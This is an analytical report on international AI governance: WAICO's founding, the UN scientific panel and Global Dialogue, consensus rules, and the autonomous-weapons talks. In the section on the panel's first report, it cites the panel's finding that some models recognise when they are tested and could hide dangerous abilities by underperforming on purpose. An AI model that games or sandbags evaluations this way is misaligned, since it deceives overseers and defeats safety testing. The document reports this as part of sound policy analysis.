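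Such bodies can influence even countries that are not members. In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force named 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, none of them a member. Banks are wary of customers in listed places, so a listed country can lose business under rules it had no part in making. Many listed countries changed their laws to get off the list. Russia was on it in 2000 and had become a member by 2003.

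The Task Force could do this because its members controlled access to the world's main financial centres. The threat of losing that access substituted for legal authority, and it worked best against small countries. A club has much less leverage over its own largest members, and the most it can ask of them is to consent to inspections.

### Why inspectors need consent

Suppose 192 of the 193 UN member states voted for an Assembly resolution creating an AI inspectorate, and the country with the largest AI data centres cast the only vote against. The Assembly could give the inspectorate staff and a budget, and even make the objecting country pay a share of the cost. But that country would have no legal duty to let the inspectors in. The other 192 wouldn't either, because voting for a recommendation does not oblige a country to follow it.

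The Assembly met this limit in 1956, during the Suez crisis, when it created the UN Emergency Force, the first armed UN peacekeeping force, but could not station it anywhere without the host country's consent. Troops reached Egypt within about ten days, but they operated only on the Egyptian side of the armistice line because Israel refused to admit them. In May 1967 Egypt told them to leave. Secretary-General U Thant withdrew them, and war broke out the next month.

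A state acquires an international duty to admit inspectors mainly by joining a treaty that requires it or by having the Security Council impose it. The Council's authority also comes from a treaty, through Article 25 of the UN Charter, even when the Council uses it to coerce a state, as it did with Iraq.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest example of the treaty path. States spent more than a decade negotiating the ban, opened the convention for signature in January 1993 and brought it into force in April 1997. Its organization in The Hague began inspections only after that. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at a site in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. This is about as strong a power as states have ever granted to international inspectors, although no member used it in the convention's first 25 years.

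During its consultations, the UN's Advisory Body on AI heard the argument that treaty obligations would have to come before monitoring and enforcement (final report, paragraph 50). This is right about enforcement, because nobody can enforce a commitment that no state has made, but monitoring can sometimes begin without a treaty. Norway let IAEA inspectors into its reactor years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and governments could likewise invite outsiders to examine an AI developer. However, a state with something to hide can decline to invite them or withdraw the invitation.

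An exit clause limits the security that even a treaty can provide. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and announced the following month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may withdraw on three months' notice. A treaty on AI inspection would probably contain a similar clause, because governments rarely accept far-reaching security commitments without one.

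### The World AI Cooperation Organization

States have already used the treaty route for AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization is based. According to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), no country had formally announced before that day that it would join.

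The agreement defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from the RCC, a communications body of mainly post-Soviet states, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an objective.

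Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in President Vladimir Putin's office. The other founders included Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and the group included 10 African and 12 Asian countries in total, according to Stan. The United States did not sign.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Guterres among the representatives of countries and international organizations at the ceremony, which he attended as a guest. Founding the organization required the signatures of ministers and officials from member countries, including Laos and Pakistan, but not that of Guterres, who had first told reporters three years earlier that he would favour an intergovernmental body on AI.

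The next day Chinese President Xi Jinping announced the organization's creation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Guterres gave it a warm but careful endorsement. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), Guterres called WAICO the "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance", the UN's own yearly meeting. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted the line about a seat at the table but left out the next one, so a reader could easily conclude that the table Guterres meant was WAICO.

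WAICO seems to have very little power over its members. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, 孙 and 周 (2026) reported for Xinhua that it would prioritize helping countries build up their AI skills and resources through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It would also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development, and support the UN's role, including the Global Digital Compact. They described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and reported that joining it would not affect a country's dealings with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development.

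An organization with these tasks has no obvious need for inspectors. Its members could later agree to give it stronger functions, but the reassurance about constraints was part of the case for joining, and some governments may have signed because of it. The absence of inspectors probably also helps explain why the agreement was ready for signature within a year, while the IAEA's statute took almost three. The IAEA negotiations included both superpowers and had to settle who would inspect whom.

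孙 and 周 also reported that the agreement covers the organization's structure, decision-making procedure and membership, among other subjects, but they did not report how it will vote or how many ratifications the agreement needs. The voting rule will determine how much influence China has as founder and host, and the ratification rule determines when WAICO legally exists. The IAEA's founders required ratifications from particular powers, whereas an agreement that needs only a handful from any of its signatories could take effect before most of them had ratified it.

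More states signed after the ceremony, including Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth as many members as the UN, so the word "global" in Xinhua's headline describes what its founders want it to become.

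Chinese officials call a country a founding member once it has signed, but signing was not the last step for the largest signatories. China's legislature did not vote to ratify the agreement until 6 November, 16 weeks after the ceremony. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported the vote, and Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) printed the decision in full.

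China was the first country to ratify, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). His remarks showed that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was still being set up, nearly four months after Xi had announced its creation. Guo said China would push to get it running, focusing on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, and would welcome more members.

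Russia followed within days. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a government decree accepting the agreement, Казаков (2026) reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The decree instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that Beijing, not the UN, keeps the official record of who has joined.

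WAICO has no formal place in the UN system. Its members intend to explore cooperation with the UN and other organizations, according to 孙 and 周. WAICO would need the General Assembly's approval to become a specialized agency. The United States could vote against approval but not veto it.

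## How did member states turn the UN's AI proposals into a panel and a dialogue?

While China was pursuing a treaty, UN members were negotiating a resolution on AI. On 26 August 2025, a month after China proposed WAICO, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting. Guterres's Advisory Body had recommended a similar panel and dialogue. The drafts of the resolution are public, so anyone can see which parts of those recommendations governments kept and which they removed.

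### Seven recommendations

In its final report of September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence made seven recommendations. One was a scientific panel that would publish a yearly report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Another was that governments meet twice a year to compare policies and voluntarily tell one another about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their national agencies. A third was a standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and tests, because the organizations that write AI standards had no agreed meaning for words such as "fairness" and "safety".

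The other four recommendations dealt mostly with resources. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* described them as a network of centres offering expertise, training data and computing power, a fund for countries with little money for AI, common standards for training data, and an AI office in the Secretariat to see the other proposals through.

Governments were already negotiating two of the proposals, a scientific panel and a global dialogue, before the Advisory Body published its final report. Both had been in drafts of the Global Digital Compact since April 2024, and governments adopted the Compact on 22 September, three days after the report came out. If the Advisory Body influenced those drafts, it must have done so mainly through its interim report of December 2023. In the Compact, states committed to both the panel and the dialogue but left the details to a later negotiation.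 They did less about the other five recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A yearly report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | The Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026; it owes one report a year, and further briefs are optional |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, with voluntary reports of AI incidents | The Assembly created a yearly meeting, first held in July 2026, and left incident reports off its list of topics |
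| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards | States urged standards bodies to work together but created no exchange; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a specialized agency, opened a database of AI standards with partners in 2025 |
| Capacity network | Linked centres offering expertise, data and computing power | Guterres invited states to nominate centres, and more than 20 had done so by July 2026 |
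| Global fund | Public and private donations for countries with few resources | States asked for voluntary financing options; Guterres was still preparing recommendations for a fund in July 2026 |
| Data framework | Common standards for training data and its origins | States created none, but asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | A small office near the Secretary-General to connect the other proposals | States created none, but approved an office for digital technology as a whole in December 2024 |

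The fund has moved slowly. In the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's idea into account, according to the UN's tracking page, *Objective 5.9*. In a report dated 2 July 2025, he discussed how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, UN India reported. In July 2026, almost two years after the Advisory Body recommended the fund, he promised to submit his own recommendations for it "shortly", according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

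The capacity network was easier to start because Guterres could invite governments to nominate a centre, and any interested government could do so without waiting for the others.

### What the Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue through resolution 79/325, the four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

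Each year the panel must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so its scientists can tell governments how well a safeguard works but not that they should require it. They may add shorter briefs when they see a need, and their co-chairs report to the Assembly in a discussion up to twice a year.

The Global Dialogue takes place once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York and always alongside an existing UN meeting. Companies, researchers and civil society groups take part as well as governments. The Assembly's president appoints two Co-Chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

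Neither the panel nor the Dialogue is an intergovernmental body. The panel's members do not represent states, and governments can discuss AI at the Dialogue but cannot make decisions there. The Assembly also barred both from dealing with military AI, although the same model can be used to write a company's emails and to help an army choose targets.

The Secretary-General has to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", using staff and money the UN already has. Governments, companies and foundations can also donate, and the UN must make their donations public. When the Assembly reviews the Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, it may decide whether both should continue. Governments could therefore close the panel or change its task before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

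### What changed in the drafts

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. After consultations in January and February 2025, they circulated an outline, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). A full draft followed in March. *AI governance cooperation*, a page that collects the documents, lists five revisions between 15 May and 1 August.

In the outline, the panel would look for future developments, give "early warnings" about fast-moving AI technologies and start research into what countries lacked. None of these tasks remained in the second revision, which the UN published on 4 June. The panel would instead summarize and analyse existing research. This is a serious loss for advanced AI, because published research can lag well behind the systems and companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves. The panel can still warn of dangers in a brief,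 but it has no duty to watch for them.

The method of choosing members changed repeatedly. In the outline, a selection committee would oversee open nominations. In the March draft, the Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member expert committee within the panel, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In May, negotiators tried a 20-member appointment committee, with states electing half and the Secretary-General naming the rest, as CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reported. By June they had settled on the final arrangement, in which the Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them.

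A dispute about the panel's independence lay behind this. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, described it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel so they could guide its administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The IPCC's experience lends some support to both sides. Governments take its reports seriously partly because they approve the summaries, but that approval has become harder to get as climate science has become more political.

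The later drafts show how closely governments bargained over the list. The third revision, published on 24 June, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The fourth, published on 17 July, replaced this with a limit of two per affiliation, which would have stopped one company or university from dominating the panel but allowed any number of Americans or Chinese. It also removed a promise of "due consideration" for governments' nominees. The final text has both limits and restores the promise.

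Negotiators did tighten some rules. They required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest from the third revision onward, after only encouraging it in the second.

Member states found it harder to agree on what the Dialogue should lead to. The second revision provided for a chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review. The third provided for consultations on a separate Assembly resolution on AI. Under the fourth, governments would negotiate a declaration of "common understandings" that companies and other groups could also endorse. The final text dropped both the resolution and the declaration. Instead, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations among governments to agree on common understandings, which will feed into the review. Governments must still agree on these understandings, but they do not have to negotiate a formal text that each would later have to defend.

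The staff arrangements also became weaker. The outline gave the panel and the Dialogue a secretariat within the UN, but from the second revision on, the Secretary-General only had to "facilitate" support from existing resources. Oweke attributed this to distrust of the UN's own agencies, which compete for donors and for control of digital policy. Governments refused to entrust the work to the new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and turned to a working group of many UN agencies. The Dialogue ended up with a joint secretariat coordinated by ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Advisory Body had wanted one AI office to coordinate the UN's efforts, but governments spread the work among the agencies that office was supposed to connect.

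The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the UN's account of the meeting, and Denmark's delegate welcomed the consensus on behalf of the European Union. The United States did not demand a recorded vote on the AI resolution, though at the same meeting it demanded one on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that resolution.

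Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, praised the resolution's level of detail, while Oweke called it vague and blamed political expediency. They were looking at different aspects of the resolution, which is precise about membership and timetables but contains no procedure for writing the panel's reports or settling disagreements among its members. It also doesn't assign anyone to write such a procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides these rules.

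### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres recommended 40, and the Assembly considered his list on 12 February 2026. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

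The American delegate stated a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". According to the UN, she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence" and urged the organization to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technologies.

The objection is legally weak. Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote economic and social cooperation, and a panel that summarizes research and cannot regulate anything easily fits that description. The objection makes more sense as a statement about priorities, or as a precaution against what the panel might become. The United States also raised it late, six months after letting the founding resolution pass.

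Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. There was a single vote on all 40 names, so Ukraine could not oppose only this one, and it abstained. Mexico's delegate regretted that there had been a vote on the list at all.

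Despite American opposition, two of the panel's 40 members are from the United States, the most any country may have. Only China and Germany have as many. Oweke pointed out that four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although governments had broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry. The disclosure rule makes such ties visible but does not remove them. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The request was sensible because governments had not managed to write those rules themselves.

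### The panel's first report

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a UN press release (2026). By comparison, an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less reliable because some models have memorized the answers and some can recognize when they are being tested, which could let them hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose. The panel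 concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

It also gave figures for the concentration of AI development. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of these models.

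The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This is useful to governments, but it isn't a policy recommendation.

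Elsewhere, the panel came closer to the limits of its mandate. It wrote that national AI safety institutes "may help" countries build their capacity to govern AI, and said the same of Guterres's proposed fund. These endorsements are mild, but the Assembly is still considering the fund, and a government that opposes it could reasonably ask whether the scientists had begun to take sides.

The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time they have it. Its own report soon became an example. In July the panel expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to "soon" complete work that takes programmers days or weeks. By December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Any yearly report will have this problem, so how current the panel's evidence is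 will depend largely on how often it uses its freedom to publish briefs.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the definition of AI systems in the panel's report as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who design and train them. He feared that laws based on such a definition would make those people harder to hold to account. This is a fair criticism of the definition, and definitions from UN documents do find their way into laws. It is less fair to the report as a whole, in which the panel states that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms".

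### The first Global Dialogue

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 July, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue. More than 3,000 people took part over two days, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. At least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation, although Guterres told participants 193 nations were stepping through the door together.

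ITU reported that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment". States signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945.

In his speech, Guterres called for common baselines and evaluation methods, a request he would repeat at the Security Council in November. He wanted humans to make the final decision in high-stakes matters such as justice and healthcare. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would, before releasing any AI system that children can use, test whether it is safe for them under independent oversight. The Assembly had limited the Dialogue to civilian AI, but it has much less control over what a Secretary-General says there, and Guterres also called for a ban on weapons that select and attack people without human control.

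The meeting produced a Co-Chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* condensed into four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
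- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Probably no government would have to change a law because of this list. It includes children and capacity, but not common baselines for advanced AI. The Co-Chairs wrote the summary themselves and no government had to accept it, so it is not an agreement. The Geneva meeting did produce the discussion and summary that the Assembly had asked for. The lack of rules is due more to the Assembly's resolution than to the meeting.

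The discussion itself had some value. It covered the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), and many of the governments present have no seat in smaller AI forums. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups called the meeting a welcome beginning but asked for a stronger second one.

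### How much of this was Guterres's doing?

The Assembly established the panel by resolution. Without that resolution, Guterres could have appointed only another advisory body of his own. The Republic, an American newspaper, got this wrong when it reported the February vote and described him as the man "who established the panel". The mistake is understandable because he had promoted the idea and picked all 40 members.

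Canada and France had also proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018, and in 2023 the British government commissioned an international report on AI safety led by Bengio. Guterres helped bring a similar idea into the General Assembly, where small countries could vote on it and the United States could not veto it. The UN panel's members were appointed with the votes of 117 governments. A panel that the leading AI powers had set up among themselves would not have had that backing, though it might well have had better access to the companies.

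The Secretary-General's greatest direct influence on the panel was probably his choice of members, because its reports will depend heavily on who writes them. The Assembly could have rejected his list but accepted it unchanged. He had much less control over the panel's task and resources. Governments dropped the early warnings and the dedicated secretariat, and halved the number of meetings his advisers had recommended.

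Member states will also decide what comes next. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek the common understandings that governments would not promise to put in a declaration. Guterres gave states a year to develop a framework for AI risks, and that year ends in November 2027. By then, the General Assembly will be two months into the session in which it may decide whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue.

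## Which forums need everyone to agree, and what does that do to AI decisions?

In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel and lost by 117 votes to two. It could be outvoted because the UN does not need every member's agreement. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required every member at a meeting to agree to most decisions, but the UN Charter dropped that rule in 1945. Governments now vote often. In 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved 63 texts and took recorded votes on 49 of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

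Several other forums that deal with AI do need everyone to agree, or at least not to object.

| Forum | Members | What a decision needs | Where the rule comes from | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 | Agreement of all members, leaving out any that abstain | Article 6 of its convention | Any member |
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Custom | Any member |
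| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Custom | Any member, in principle |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 | Consensus | Rules and practice of its meetings | Any party |
| Council of Europe | 46 | Two thirds of votes cast to open a treaty for signature; unanimity of votes cast for recommendations to governments | Article 20 of its statute and a 1993 resolution | Nobody, for a treaty |
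| UNESCO | 194 | Simple majority for a recommendation, two thirds for a convention | Article IV of its constitution | Nobody |
| International Telecommunication Union | 194 | Simple majority for most questions, two thirds to amend its constitution | Its constitution and conference rules | Nobody |
| General Assembly | 193 | Simple majority, or two thirds on important questions | Article 18 of the UN Charter | Nobody |
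| Security Council | 15 | Nine votes and, except on procedure, no veto | Article 27 of the UN Charter | Any of the five permanent members |

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has an unusual clause that lets a member stay out of a measure without blocking it. Its 1960 convention requires "mutual agreement" for decisions, which bind members, and for recommendations, which do not. If a member abstains, the others can go ahead, and the result applies only to them. Suppose 37 members wanted to make developers report serious AI incidents and one did not. That government could abstain and exempt only itself, or vote against the rule and block it for everyone. The clause therefore works only if the dissenter is willing to let the others go ahead, and a government whose companies would face the new rule in 37 foreign markets probably wouldn't be.

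The G7 and the G20 have no charter and so no written voting rule. Officials negotiate a text before each summit until nobody objects to it. But a determined host can depart from this custom. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and opposed any leaders' declaration in its absence. South Africa issued one anyway, covering AI among other subjects, and Argentina declined to endorse it.

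UNESCO and the Council of Europe allow voting but habitually avoid it. UNESCO's members could have adopted its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI by a simple majority, but they negotiated until they reached consensus. At the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, governments have agreed since 1994 not to insist on the unanimity rule for recommendations.

### How much harder is agreement in a large group?

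Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text and decides independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* governments objects is then 0.99 to the power of *n*. This is 93 per cent for the G7's seven members, 68 per cent for the OECD's 38 members, 28 per cent for the 128 parties to the weapons convention, and 14 per cent for the UN's 193 members. Under majority voting these objections would hardly matter, because on average only about two of the 193 governments would object.

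The arithmetic shows why a rule that works in a small club can fail in a large organization, even when almost everyone is willing. But it is a poor forecast. About 80 per cent of all Assembly resolutions pass without a vote, far more than the 14 per cent it predicts. In the First Committee in 2025, 14 of 63 texts, or 22 per cent, passed without a vote. Both bodies have the same number of members, so the subject must matter a great deal.

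The model wrongly assumes that governments decide independently. The EU's 27 members usually take a common position in UN debates. If they always did so, the Assembly would have 167 independent deciders and the chance of agreement would rise from 14 to 19 per cent. If all 193 governments objected to the same texts, the chance would be 99 per cent.

Governments also bargain over their objections. A chair can often satisfy an objector by deleting a sentence, and the resulting text would count as a success in the model even though it says less. Bargaining can also make agreement harder, because a delegation can withhold consent on one point to gain something on another. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft on autonomous weapons by a group of government experts, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A dispute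 over one part of the draft could therefore undo the experts' provisional agreement on other parts.

Some countries' objections also carry more weight than others. At the climate talks in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected loudly to the final agreement. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and declared the agreement adopted. A chair would be very unlikely to overrule the United States or Russia that way in talks on weapons.

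### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the clearest test of how requiring consensus affects AI policy. Governments have discussed the same question under two rules. In Geneva, they work by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In New York, they vote in the General Assembly.

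The convention's parties held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this wording a "carefully crafted formula". Governments that wanted a treaty could read "instrument" to mean one, while "without prejudging its nature" left the question open for those that didn't.

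By September 2025, 42 countries considered the experts' draft good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). In it, the parties agreed on a definition of the weapons after 12 years of meetings. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

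The Assembly moved faster. Its First Committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to five, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The full Assembly adopted it that December with 152 votes in favour and has returned to the subject every year since. Computer Weekly listed the opponents in the committee vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) listed the countries that opposed or abstained on the second resolution, and the UN did the same for the third.

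| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (committee) | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| December 2024 (full Assembly) | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 (full Assembly) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

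The resolutions asked for less than a treaty, though campaigners often treat these totals as support for one. The first stressed an "urgent need" to address the problem. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) explained that the second opened talks in New York to all UN members, including those outside the convention. The third called on the convention's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States voted for the first resolution while opposing a treaty. A better measure of support for a treaty is Stop Killer Robots' count of states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. It stood at 98 in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That is still a majority of the convention's parties if most of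 the 98 belong to it, but it is far fewer than 164.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for the review conference that was to decide the next step. In 2023, Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. In a video message to the conference, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol.

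*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to that proposal. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on delegates' accounts of the closed meetings, but he is specific about the sequence of drafts. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. During the week, a clear majority backed talks on a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate".

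On Friday night the majority began making concessions. They replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. By about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

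The experts now have two more years to develop an instrument. The parties will then decide whether to make it binding, and any one of them will be able to block that decision too.

JURIST reported that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

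Thöni can fairly claim some progress. In 2021 the parties told the experts to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2026 they told them to elaborate "an instrument". But the verb was still "elaborate", and the majority had given up nearly everything else it wanted.

Opposition from the military powers would have limited a treaty under any voting rule. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The consensus rule also let them stop other states from negotiating a protocol under the convention. If a majority could have started negotiations, Russia and the United States could have stayed out of the resulting protocol, because the convention's protocols bind only the states that accept them.

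### What agreement did to summit texts

The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have no membership or decision rule. The host circulates a declaration, and each government chooses whether to sign. A refusal doesn't block the text, but hosts want long lists of signatures, so they write declarations that many governments will accept.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable AI models. It committed them mainly to further discussion and research.

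France hosted a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and broadened the subject to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The summit's statement had about 60 signatories, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

Britain and the United States had different objections to the statement. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry as it's taking off", according to Global Issues' *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution*. Adding more about security risks might have won over London, but would probably have made the statement less attractive to Washington.

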